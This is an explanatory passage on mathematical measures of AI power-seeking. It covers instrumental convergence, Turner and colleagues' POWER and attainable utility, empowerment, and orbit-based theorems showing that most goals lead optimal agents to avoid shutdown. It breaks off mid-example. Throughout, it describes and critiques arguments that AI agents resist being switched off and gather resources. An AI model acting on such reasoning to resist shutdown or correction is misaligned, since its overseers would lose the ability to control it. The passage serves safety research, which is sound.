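# Measures of AI power-seeking that assume optimal policies: how they are defined and where they mislead

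## Decision processes, optimal policies and the idea of power as ability

In AI safety research, power-seeking is an artificial agent's tendency to gain or keep things that would help it with almost any goal, such as money, computing hardware or the ability to stay switched on. It matters because an agent may gather power in ways that harm people. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to study it mathematically within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They model the agent's world as a set of states and measure how much the agent could achieve from each one.

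Two measures came out of this work, much of it by Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University. Attainable utility is the best result the agent could reach for a single goal. Turner used it to build a training penalty meant to keep agents from causing side effects. POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, averages the best results over many possible goals. Both measures assume that the agent acts optimally, meaning as well as any agent could in its place.

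### The instrumental convergence thesis

The idea behind these measures predates their mathematics. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it will rate any action that lets people turn it off as very bad, and will try to stop them. It will also try to acquire matter and energy, since having more of them helps with nearly any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a conditional: if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, it should try to stay on.

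The conditional has an unstated premise, which is that the robot is good at working out what serves its goal and then acts on the answer. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defended this premise with an argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and other agents can take its money by offering it bets. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. The argument included an idealised agent from the beginning, because in the limit such a system would behave as a rational economic agent, one that always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

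The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different final goals and many kinds of situation, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. (An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental one because it serves something else.) Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The thesis is attractive because it would help us predict what an agent will do without knowing its final goals. Bostrom needed a way to do this because he argued in the same paper that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

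Bostrom qualified his version. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that cannot easily gather resources may find that they are not worth the effort. Bostrom also did not accept that the threat of exploitation gives every agent a strong reason to remove its inconsistencies, since an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit them loses little by keeping a few. Even where convergence holds, an observer can use it to predict which instrumental values the agent will pursue, but not which actions it will take to pursue them.

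These early papers make little use of the word "power". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains how it came to cover most of the list. An agent has at least some power to pursue its goals until it is destroyed, and resources, information and sharper reasoning increase what it can do.

### Would help the goal, or will be pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's sentence joins with the word "implying". Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee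 of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also matter. An agent with several goals does not sacrifice all the others to serve one.

Thorstad adds that even Goal Pursuit is too weak to support the argument that AI threatens human survival. That argument requires agents to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, but many agents pursue power in moderation, such as most people who want a salary but do not want to rule the world.

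One could reply that the bank example counts only some of the agent's values. If the goal covers everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, then robbery does not serve that goal, and the two claims are either both true or both false. The reply works, but anyone who makes it can no longer say that money or power helps "the goal" without first knowing what else is in the goal. It also assumes, as the mathematical models do, that the agent does whatever best serves its whole goal.

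### Why researchers wanted a formal version

By the late 2010s, researchers were divided over the informal argument that intelligent agents would have reason to seek resources and resist shutdown. Sceptics, among them Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspected that the worry came from attributing human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) set out to clarify the dispute by proving what optimal behaviour looks like in a given environment, without appealing to human psychology. If power-seeking still appeared, anthropomorphism could not be the explanation. Thorstad gives a less flattering account of the motive, which is that theorists turned to theorems because informal arguments had failed to persuade.

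Turner also had a more practical reason for writing the paper on optimal policies. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner recalled a puzzling result from early experiments with the side-effects penalty. The penalty made an agent preserve its ability to pursue randomly generated goals, and this also tended to preserve its ability to do what people really wanted, though nobody had told the agent what that was. Turner had only intuitive explanations, for instance that an agent that dies can do neither, and wrote the paper to find out what about the structure of the world links these abilities.

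The theorems that followed did not settle the general thesis. Tarsney objects that they assume a particular form of goal, a discounted sum of rewards, and make substantial assumptions about the situations the agent faces, whereas Bostrom's thesis covered a wide range of goals and situations. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has tested the thesis with decision theory instead. According to Tarsney, Gallow finds some convergent instrumental goals but does not count power-seeking among them.

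### A decision process with three states

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, or MDPs. Their MDPs have a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

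As an example, suppose a small robot has three states: Dock, Workshop and Off. At the Dock it can stay, switch itself off, or try the workshop door. The door sticks, so each try has a 50% chance of taking the robot into the Workshop and otherwise leaves it at the Dock. From the Workshop it can stay or go back to the Dock, and going back always works. Off is a terminal state, which means the robot can never leave it.

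A reward function gives each state a number, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. In this literature, it represents a goal an agent might have. In our example, the Dock is worth 0, the Workshop 3 and Off 2 (perhaps because the owner likes to save electricity). A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The robot has three available actions at the Dock, two in the Workshop and only one in Off, so there are six policies.

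To compare policies one needs to know how much later rewards count. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for each step the robot has to wait for it. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is then the expected total of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that come next. A reward of r at every step, forever, adds up to r/(1 − γ).

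Set γ at 0.9. Staying in the Workshop forever is worth 3/0.1 = 30, and staying in Off is worth 20. From the Dock, switching off straight away is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Trying the door until it opens, and then staying inside, has a value V that satisfies V = 0.9 × (½ × 30 + ½ × V), because a failed try puts the robot back where it began. This gives V ≈ 24.5. A robot that tries the door but walks straight back out every time it gets in earns only about 9.3, and one that never leaves the Dock earns nothing. The optimal policy is therefore to try the door and stay inside, and the optimal value of the Dock is 24.5. In symbols, the optimal value is the maximum over all policies π:

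V\*(s, γ) = max over π of V^π(s, γ)

The optimal policy depends on the discount rate γ, which sets how much future rewards count, even when the robot, the building and the rewards stay the same. At γ = 0.2, the door is worth about 0.42 from the Dock and switching off is worth 0.5, so the optimal policy shuts the robot down. Above γ = ½, the optimal policy sends the robot through the door instead.

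Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent most and what the agent will do disappears in an MDP if we assume the agent's policy is optimal. The reward function contains everything that counts for the agent, and an optimal policy by definition takes the actions that earn the most reward. If the best result requires staying out of Off, the assumption of optimality is enough to conclude that the agent will stay out.

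### Attainable utility and power as ability

A state's attainable utility for a given goal is its optimal value under that goal's reward function. The table lists attainable utilities for three simple goals, with γ = 0.9. For each goal, the reward is 1 for each step spent in one particular state and 0 elsewhere.

| Goal pays 1 per step in | Starting at Dock | Starting in Workshop | Starting in Off |
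|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Workshop | 8.18 | 10 | 0 |
| Off | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Average of the three | 9.06 | 9.03 | 3.33 |

Actions also have attainable utilities, called Q-values in reinforcement learning. For the goal that gives reward in the Workshop, a robot at the Dock can attain 8.18 by trying the door now, 7.36 by waiting a step first, and 0 by switching off. Turner's side-effects penalty, attainable utility preservation, is based on changes in Q-values.

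In the table, Off is worth nothing for two of the three goals, so an optimal agent with either of them avoids it, as Omohundro's chess robot would. For the third goal, Off is the best state. This is consistent with the convergence claim, which was only ever about a wide range of goals, not every goal. Much of the later dispute is about how to count those goals and what such a count is evidence of.

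The bottom row concerns power. Philosophers have defined power in many ways, and Turner and colleagues draw on a book by Faridun Sattarov for what they call the dispositional view, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If the optimal value of a state measures how well an agent there could achieve one goal, the average over many goals measures how well it could achieve a range of them. By this measure, the Dock and the Workshop give the robot nearly equal power, and Off gives it far less. POWER is this average, corrected for the reward of the state the agent already occupies and for scale.

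The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Sattarov's book *Power and Technology* contrasts dispositional power, or "power to", with episodic power, or "power over". Literacy is an example of dispositional power, since people who can read have that ability even while they sleep. Sattarov takes neither to be the one correct analysis and adds two more, the systemic power of networks and institutions and a constitutive power that creates actors and the conditions for their actions.

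Fears about AI are mostly about power over people, while an average of optimal values measures power to do things. An agent could gain a great deal of power to do things without taking anything from anyone, for instance by learning to read. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents.

### The best policy that exists

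Every number in the table comes from the best of the six policies, which is easy to find among so few. Now suppose that the robot tried the workshop door a few times, failed each time, and concluded that the door is locked. The optimal value of the Dock for the Workshop goal is still 8.18, because a policy that earns it exists, but this robot would earn 0 from the Dock. When the averages are recomputed with the policies the robot would follow, the Dock drops from 9.06 to 6.33, while the Workshop stays at 9.03 because a robot already inside doesn't need the door. The Dock, which had ranked slightly above the Workshop, now ranks well below it.

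Real systems resemble the mistaken robot more than the ideal one. Some learning algorithms provably find an optimal policy in any finite MDP, but the proofs assume unlimited time for exploration. Problems of practical size have too many states to list, so engineers store the policy in a neural network or some other approximation. The approximation may be unable to represent an optimal policy, and even if it can, training is not guaranteed to find one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal", and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They chose optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and they expect their main conclusions to carry over because the field works to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones.

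The assumption of optimality also appears outside reinforcement learning. Tarsney uses decision trees and places no restriction on what the agent values, but still scores each position by the expected utility of an agent that keeps maximising from there. Tarsney adopts maximisation as the standard account of instrumental rationality, but doubts the argument that optimisation pressure must turn every agent into a maximiser.

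An optimal policy is the best policy that exists, whether or not any agent can find it. Whether a prediction based on optimal policies holds for real agents depends largely on whether the ranking of actions stays the same when the agent's own policies replace the optimal ones. For the robot that believes the door is locked, part of the ranking stays the same. Off still comes last, at 3.33, so a prediction that the robot has more ability outside Off would be correct, but a prediction about whether it is better placed at the Dock or in the Workshop would be wrong.

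## A fork with eight states: computing POWER

Turner and colleagues introduce POWER with a world of eight states, where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or step directly into a terminal state, and it can never return to the start. Going left or right takes it to the entrance of the left or right room. Each room also has an upper and a lower state, and the agent can move to either one from the entrance.

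The only difference between the rooms is that the agent can't stay in the upper left state. In the right room, it can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but if it goes up, it has to come back down at the next step. An agent whose goal is to be in the upper left state can therefore be there only every other step.

### Visit distributions

To describe what an agent can do from a state, Turner and colleagues list where each policy would take it. The visit distribution of a policy π from a state s is

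f^{π,s}(γ) = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

where s₀ is s itself, s₁ and s₂ are the next states the policy visits, and e(s) is a list of eight numbers, with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. (In a world with chance in it, each term is an expected value.) The result is a discounted count of the agent's visits to each state. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. To find the value of the policy for some goal, multiply each entry by that state's reward and add up the products.

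The table lists every visit distribution from three of the states, with γ = 0.9.

| Starting state | What the agent does | Discounted visits |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Stays | 10 to terminal |
| Lower left | Stays | 10 to lower left |
| Lower left | Alternates | 5.26 to lower left, 4.74 to upper left |
| Lower right | Stays | 10 to lower right |
| Lower right | Alternates | 5.26 to lower right, 4.74 to upper right |
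| Lower right | Moves up and stays there | 1 to lower right, 9 to upper right |

From the start there are eleven: one that ends in the terminal state, four through the left room and six through the right.

Some of these options can be ignored when computing optimal values. In the right room, an agent that prefers one of the two states does best by settling in it, and an agent that likes both equally loses nothing by settling in either. No reward function makes alternating the only best choice there, so Turner and colleagues call its visit distribution dominated. In the left room, alternating is not dominated, because it is the best way to collect the upper state's reward repeatedly. Without the dominated option, the lower left and lower right states have two options each, so the right room's advantage comes from how good its options are.

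### From average optimal value to POWER

Next, we need a probability distribution over reward functions to represent the range of goals. Turner and colleagues mostly use the simplest one, which draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average optimal value of a state is the expected value of V\*(s, γ) over reward functions drawn from this distribution.

Turner and colleagues find two defects in this average as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, over which the agent has no control. Take a goal that rewards only the start. The optimal value of the start is 1 for that goal, although the agent has to leave at once and will never earn anything again. The average also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The terminal state scores 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, although the agent's situation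 is the same in all three cases. The definition of POWER corrects both:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward and leaves a sum of future rewards weighted by γ, γ², γ³ and so on. The weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so dividing by that total turns the sum into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step onwards, averaged over goals. It changes continuously with γ and has a limit as γ approaches 1.

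For the robot with the sticking workshop door and three equally likely goals, the same correction gives a POWER of about 0.97 at the Dock, 0.97 in the Workshop and 0.33 in Off, where the robot can achieve only one of the three goals.

### Where 1/2, 0.588 and 2/3 come from

A single draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. In general, the largest of k draws averages k/(k + 1). The POWER of each state in the fork follows from how often an agent starting there can choose between draws.

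An agent in the terminal state can only stay there and collect the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2 across reward functions, so the state's POWER is 1/2 at every discount rate.

From the lower right state, the agent can settle in either state of the room from the next step onwards. It picks the one with the larger reward, so the lower right state's POWER is 2/3, again at every discount rate.

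The lower left state takes a little more work. Call its reward x and the upper left state's reward y. If x is larger, the agent stays where it is, and if y is larger, it alternates. Either way it earns x at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. At steps 1, 3, 5 and so on it earns whichever of x and y is larger. The odd steps are therefore worth 2/3 on average and the even steps 1/2. The odd steps carry a share of 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight on the future, and the even steps carry γ/(1 + γ), which gives

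POWER(lower left, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 5.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Lower left | 5.79 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Lower right | 6.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The missing loop lowers POWER by about 0.08 when γ = 0.9. This difference shrinks to zero as γ approaches 0, because only the next step matters in that limit and the agent can reach the upper state equally well in both rooms.

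### Actions that seek POWER

POWER is defined only for states, so Turner and colleagues judge whether an action seeks power by the states it leads to. Action a seeks more POWER than action a′ if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high after a as after a′.

At the start, the agent chooses between the two entrances and the terminal state. The left entrance has the same POWER as the lower left state, because both lead to the same two states and POWER doesn't count the agent's current state. Likewise, the right entrance has the same POWER as the lower right state. At γ = 0.9, going right (0.667) therefore seeks more POWER than going left (0.588), which seeks more than going to the terminal state (0.5). A gamble that led to the right entrance or the terminal state with equal probability would have an expected POWER of 0.583, just below that of going left.

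The definition only compares actions with each other, so an action can count as seeking POWER even when it lowers the agent's POWER. With γ close to 1, the start has a POWER of about 0.81, because the agent there can still choose among the terminal state and both rooms. Every action from the start lowers the agent's POWER, and going right counts as seeking the most POWER because it lowers it the least. Most people would call this keeping options open rather than grabbing power.

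A state's POWER is at most the expected value of the largest reward across all states, because no policy can earn more than that reward per step. With eight independent uniform rewards, this upper bound is 8/9, or about 0.89. A state reaches the bound if the agent can move from that state to any state in one step and stay there.

Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER barely differs between neighbouring states when the agent is patient and can undo its move. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one with a delay of only one step. In the left room at γ = 0.9, the lower state has a POWER of 0.588 and the upper state 0.579, so they differ by 0.009, and the bound is 0.1. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.01.

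For a patient agent, then, a single step can change POWER substantially only if the agent cannot undo it in one move. The choice at the start is such a step, and so is being switched off. A robot that picks up a tool gains hardly any POWER if it could put the tool down and pick it up again just as easily, because it already had access to the tool. This is a sensible way to count abilities, though we ordinarily count possessions differently.

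### The ranking depends on the goals

All the figures for the fork so far come from one distribution, in which every state is equally likely to be worth visiting. If the distribution instead contains a single goal, to be in the terminal state, then the terminal state has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and every state in the two rooms has a POWER of 0. The start also has a POWER of 1, because the agent can step from there into the terminal state. Under a distribution that rewards only the lower left state, that state has more POWER than any state in the right room.

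A less extreme distribution can also reverse the order. POWER is an expected value, so for a mixture of two distributions it is the weighted average of the POWER under each. Suppose that a fraction p of the goals reward only the terminal state and the rest come from the uniform distribution. The terminal state then has a POWER of p + (1 − p)/2, and the lower right state has (1 − p) · 2/3. The terminal state has the higher POWER once p exceeds 1/7. If the terminal state represents shutdown, and more than one in seven goals reward only shutdown, the agent has more POWER when it is shut down than in the lower right state.

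A claim that one state gives an agent more POWER than another is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution of goals used in the average. On AXRP, Turner said he expected power under a uniform distribution over goals to correlate well with what we think of as real-world power, at least in limited environments. That may be right about our intuitions, since we also think of money and freedom as useful whatever one wants, but it gives no reason to think that a trained system's goals are spread uniformly over states. In their main theorems, Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by asking how many rearrangements of the rewards would favour each state.

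### Empowerment, a measure without goals

Empowerment is an older measure that does not refer to goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a motive that an organism or robot could follow when it has no particular task. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open yet.

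Empowerment is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it senses afterwards. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Here the agent's actions are the message and the later state of the world is what comes out at the other end. For a horizon of n steps,

𝔈ₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(a; sₙ)

where a is a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, p(a) is a way of choosing such sequences at random, and sₙ is the state at the end. The mutual information I(a; sₙ) measures, in bits, how much an observer who sees only the final state learns about which actions the agent took. If actions have certain outcomes, and the agent senses the whole state, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps.

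In the fork, the terminal state has an empowerment of 0 bits. The lower left and lower right states each have an empowerment of 1 bit, because from either one the agent can end up in either of two states at any horizon. Empowerment therefore ranks the two rooms equally. It doesn't reflect the left room's drawback, which is that the agent can't remain in the upper state along the way, because it depends only on where the agent can be at step n.

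In one of Turner and colleagues' counterexamples, a state's empowerment alternates between values depending on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never converges. They also object that the horizon is an arbitrary choice unrelated to the agent's discount rate. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) likewise treats empowerment as a function of both the state and the horizon. Another counterexample compares two worlds in which the agent passes through one of several earlier states and then reaches one of several later ones. In the first world it can choose the two independently, and in the second its earlier choice restricts the later one. Empowerment is the same in both worlds at every horizon, but POWER differs because an agent that wants a particular combination may be able to get it only in the first.

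They concede that one could adjust empowerment to handle them, perhaps by measuring the capacity between actions and whole trajectories under fixed policies. In the fork, this version gives 0 bits to the terminal state, 1 bit to the lower left state and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to the lower right. The order now agrees with POWER, but partly by luck, because the third trajectory from the lower right state comes from the dominated option of alternating forever. Without that option, both lower states would be back at 1 bit.

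Others have since developed empowerment in this direction. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) define a version in which the agent can react to events along the way, and report that it works better in noisy environments. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use a similar version for whole trajectories, and show that empowerment can still be high when the agent can achieve none of its goals.

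In one example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to reach it, and a robot decides which of the person's controls work. If the robot enables seven switches that don't affect any of the goals, the person can flip one of them or none at each step. That makes 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't reach any goal. If the robot enables the controls that lead to the goals, the person can reach any one of the four with certainty, at any of the three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 trajectories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore enable the seven switches rather than the controls that lead to the goals.

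POWER avoids this result only if its goals don't depend on the switches. With the four goals equally likely, the person's POWER is 0 at the switchboard and 1 with the useful controls. But suppose we remove the time limit, make the person very patient, and give every state an independent uniform reward, as in the fork. The seven switches have 128 settings, each with its own reward, so the switchboard's POWER is 128/129. With the useful controls, the person can choose only among the four goals and staying put, which gives 5/6. POWER is now higher at the switchboard too. Because the result depends on which states are given their own rewards, anyone using POWER has to decide which differences between states matter. Empowerment requires the same decision. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines it with a sensor that selects the parts of the state the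 agent seeks to control, and such a sensor could exclude the switches.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make that decision explicit. They object that empowerment "lacks a clear interpretation in terms of the capability to attain *goals*", and build a measure of human power from the discounted probability that a person would attain each goal in a given set. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with this kind of measure in 1,000 random one-step environments, where every outcome was a possible goal, so no outcome was irrelevant. Even there, the two measures ranked only about four in five pairs of states the same way.

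Empowerment also assumes an ideal agent, as POWER does, because it is a maximum over every way of choosing actions, including ways the agent would never discover. Heitzig and Potham instead base their calculation on a model of how the person would pursue each goal, including the person's mistakes. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for suboptimal agents on the same principle.

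## Pac-Man and the off switch: what "most reward functions" means

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man to explain what it means for most goals to favour staying alive. The player stands at a junction with a ghost to the left and a cherry and an apple to the right. The game ends when the player reaches any of the three, and, as in the original game, the player dies when they touch a ghost.

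A goal here is any assignment of numbers to the three endings, regardless of the game's usual score. The paper's first example is perverse, with death worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. An optimal agent with this goal goes left. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the endings.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
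| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two of the six goals send the agent to the ghost, and four send it to the fruit. Death gets the 10 as often as each fruit does. Survival is optimal for more goals only because two of the three endings are on the fruit side of the junction.

### Orbits

The six goals in the table form an orbit. In general, the orbit of a reward function consists of all the reward functions one can make from it by permuting which states get which rewards. Turner and colleagues count an inequality as true for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy its strict reverse. In symbols, f ≥most g means that for every reward function R,

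#{R′ in the orbit of R : f(R′) > g(R′)} ≥ #{R′ in the orbit of R : f(R′) < g(R′)}

In the Pac-Man example, f is 1 if going right is optimal and 0 if it isn't, and g is defined the same way for going left.

Ties don't count. If death and the cherry are both worth 10 and the apple is worth nothing, the orbit has only three members. Two of them put one 10 on the ghost and the other on a fruit, so dying and surviving are equally good. The third puts both 10s on fruit, so the count is one for survival and none for death. An even split also satisfies the definition, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, but it is also stronger in that every orbit has to meet the definition.

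To prove such a claim, we look for a permutation that turns each goal favouring the smaller set of options into a different goal favouring the larger set. Here, we can swap the rewards of the ghost and the cherry. This turns the two goals that favour death into two different goals that favour the cherry, so at least as many goals favour survival as death. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a goal that favours the apple still favours the apple after the swap. Swapping the rewards of the ghost and the apple gives two more goals that favour survival, so twice as many goals favour survival as death.

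The 2021 definition, in the final version of the paper on optimal policies, does not include that ratio. Turner and Tadepalli later added a version with "at least n times as many" and replaced optimality with retargetability, a weaker condition on how the agent chooses.

The 2021 theorems consider permutations of probability distributions over reward functions, with a single reward function as a special case. Earlier versions assumed that every state draws its reward from the same distribution, because someone who can tailor the distribution can make any part of the world look attractive. The 2021 theorems allow a tailored distribution but count all its permutations too, which together make up its orbit.

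In the fork with eight states, the distribution that rewards only the terminal state has an orbit of eight members, each rewarding a different state. The lower right state has more POWER in two of them, the terminal state has more in one, and the two states tie in the other five. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member and the inequality must hold for that member.

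The definition doesn't refer to the goals that agents actually have. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the inference from such results to real agents. Turner's later essay *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that a prediction also requires a view of how an AI selects its plans.

### More options, more POWER

Turner and colleagues apply the same kind of swap to whole futures. An agent's options at a state are the visit distributions available from that state. Let φ be a relabelling that swaps some states in pairs and leaves the rest unchanged. If φ turns every undominated option at state s′ into an option at state s, then s contains a copy of the options at s′.

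According to their Proposition 6.6, a state that contains such a copy has at least as much POWER for most distributions, whatever the discount rate. Write F(s) for the options at s and F_nd(s′) for the undominated options at s′. Then

if φ·F_nd(s′) ⊆ F(s), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1

The two rooms of the fork meet this condition. Swapping the two lower states with each other, and the two upper states with each other, turns staying in the lower left state into staying in the lower right, and alternating in the left room into alternating in the right. Alternating in the right room is a dominated option, but it is still the copy that the proposition requires. Moving up and staying there in the right room is an undominated option that has no counterpart in the left room, so the inequality does not hold in the other direction.

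Proposition 6.9 extends the comparison to actions. Suppose the options an agent keeps by taking action a contain a copy of the options it keeps by taking action a′. Then a tends to seek more POWER, and it also tends to be optimal. Let F(s | a) be the visit distributions from s of all policies that take a there, and let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that a is optimal for a reward function drawn from a given distribution. If φ·F(s | a′) ⊆ F(s | a), then for every γ

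E[POWER after a] ≥most E[POWER after a′], provided the agent can't get back to s after taking a′

P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ), provided the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions at s

At the start of the fork, going right satisfies both provisos when compared with going left. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, going right is optimal for about 47% of goals, going left for 29% and stepping into the terminal state for 24%. Because the proposition compares two actions at a time, going right "tends to be optimal" compared with either alternative, even though more than half of the goals favour one of the other two actions.

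### Where patient agents settle

A copy has to match the original step by step, a condition that Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to satisfy. One extra step of waiting is enough to break the match. Suppose that one state leads, after a step with no choice, to three states where the agent can settle, and that another leads directly to a choice of two such states. With uniform rewards, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, but the first state has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3. For a less patient agent, the delay lowers POWER by more than the third option raises it.

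As γ approaches 1, the journey stops mattering and the result depends on where the agent ends up. To describe this case, they use recurrent state distributions, or RSDs, which give the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run:

d^{π,s} = limit, as γ approaches 1, of (1 − γ) · f^{π,s}(γ)

In the fork, an agent that enters the terminal state has an RSD with 1 for that state and 0 for all others. An agent that alternates between the two states in the left room has ½ for each. A policy is average-optimal if its RSD gives the highest available average reward per step, no matter how long the agent takes to reach those states.

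Proposition 6.12 is the counterpart of Proposition 6.6 for this case. If the RSDs available from s contain a copy of the undominated RSDs available from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ at γ = 1 for most distributions over reward functions.

Theorem 6.13 is about behaviour. Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs available from the same starting state. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the remaining undominated RSDs spend no time in any state used by D or D′. Then

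P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average)

where P(D, average) is the probability that some average-optimal policy has an RSD in D. In the fork, let D be the ways of ending up in the right room and D′ the ways of ending up in the left. The swap from before maps D′ into D, and the only undominated RSD left over is in the terminal state, which belongs to neither room. Average-optimal agents therefore tend to end up on the right rather than on the left.

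Corollary 6.14 follows when D′ contains a single ending. Let x be a state where the agent can stay forever, such as a terminal state, and suppose there is at least one other state y that the agent can reach and stay in. Then

P(all RSDs except x, average) ≥most P(x alone, average)

The proof swaps x and y, just as the earlier argument swapped the ghost and the cherry. There are no other RSDs to check for overlap, because D and D′ together include all of them. With a third state to stay in, the reverse inequality fails.

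### From Pac-Man to the off switch

In a fuller version of Pac-Man, dying now leads to one "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach other "game over" states later. If the player can reach any of these with certainty, Corollary 6.14 applies, and for most reward functions some average-optimal policy avoids the immediate death. The player may still die later, since the corollary only concerns the immediate death. By similar reasoning, most patient agents would prolong a game of noughts and crosses.

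The corollary applies to shutdown exactly as it did to the ghost if we represent the switched-off agent by a single terminal state, and if the agent has some way to prevent shutdown and at least one other state where it could remain.

An early version of the paper, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, analyzes a small grid from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The agent can stop on any of eleven squares, one of which represents shutdown. If every square's reward is drawn from the same distribution, a sufficiently patient agent avoids the shutdown square for 10/11 of reward functions. If the agent will end up on that square unless it intervenes, intervening is optimal for the same 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated the intervention is, because a delay of fixed length matters very little to a sufficiently patient agent.

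The fraction depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. The grid has one square for Off and ten for everything else. But the world goes on after an agent is switched off, so a modeller could split Off into twenty states according to what the agent left behind. If the agent could choose among all twenty, some form of shutdown would be the best ending for 20 of 30 equally likely goals. The corollary would still hold for each of the twenty states individually, but it would no longer imply that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

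No theorem in the final paper covers resource acquisition. An early version answered "yes" to the question of whether optimal farsighted agents usually acquire resources, but the final version only conjectures that they tend to, extrapolating from the results about options. According to its conclusion, seeking control "will often involve" resisting shutdown, but only "perhaps" monopolising resources.

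### College or trade school

Optimal agents don't always head for the states with the most POWER. Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2019), gives a counterexample in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, using a story suggested by Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the paper. A school leaver can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. People can still go to college after finishing trade school, but they can't go to trade school after college.

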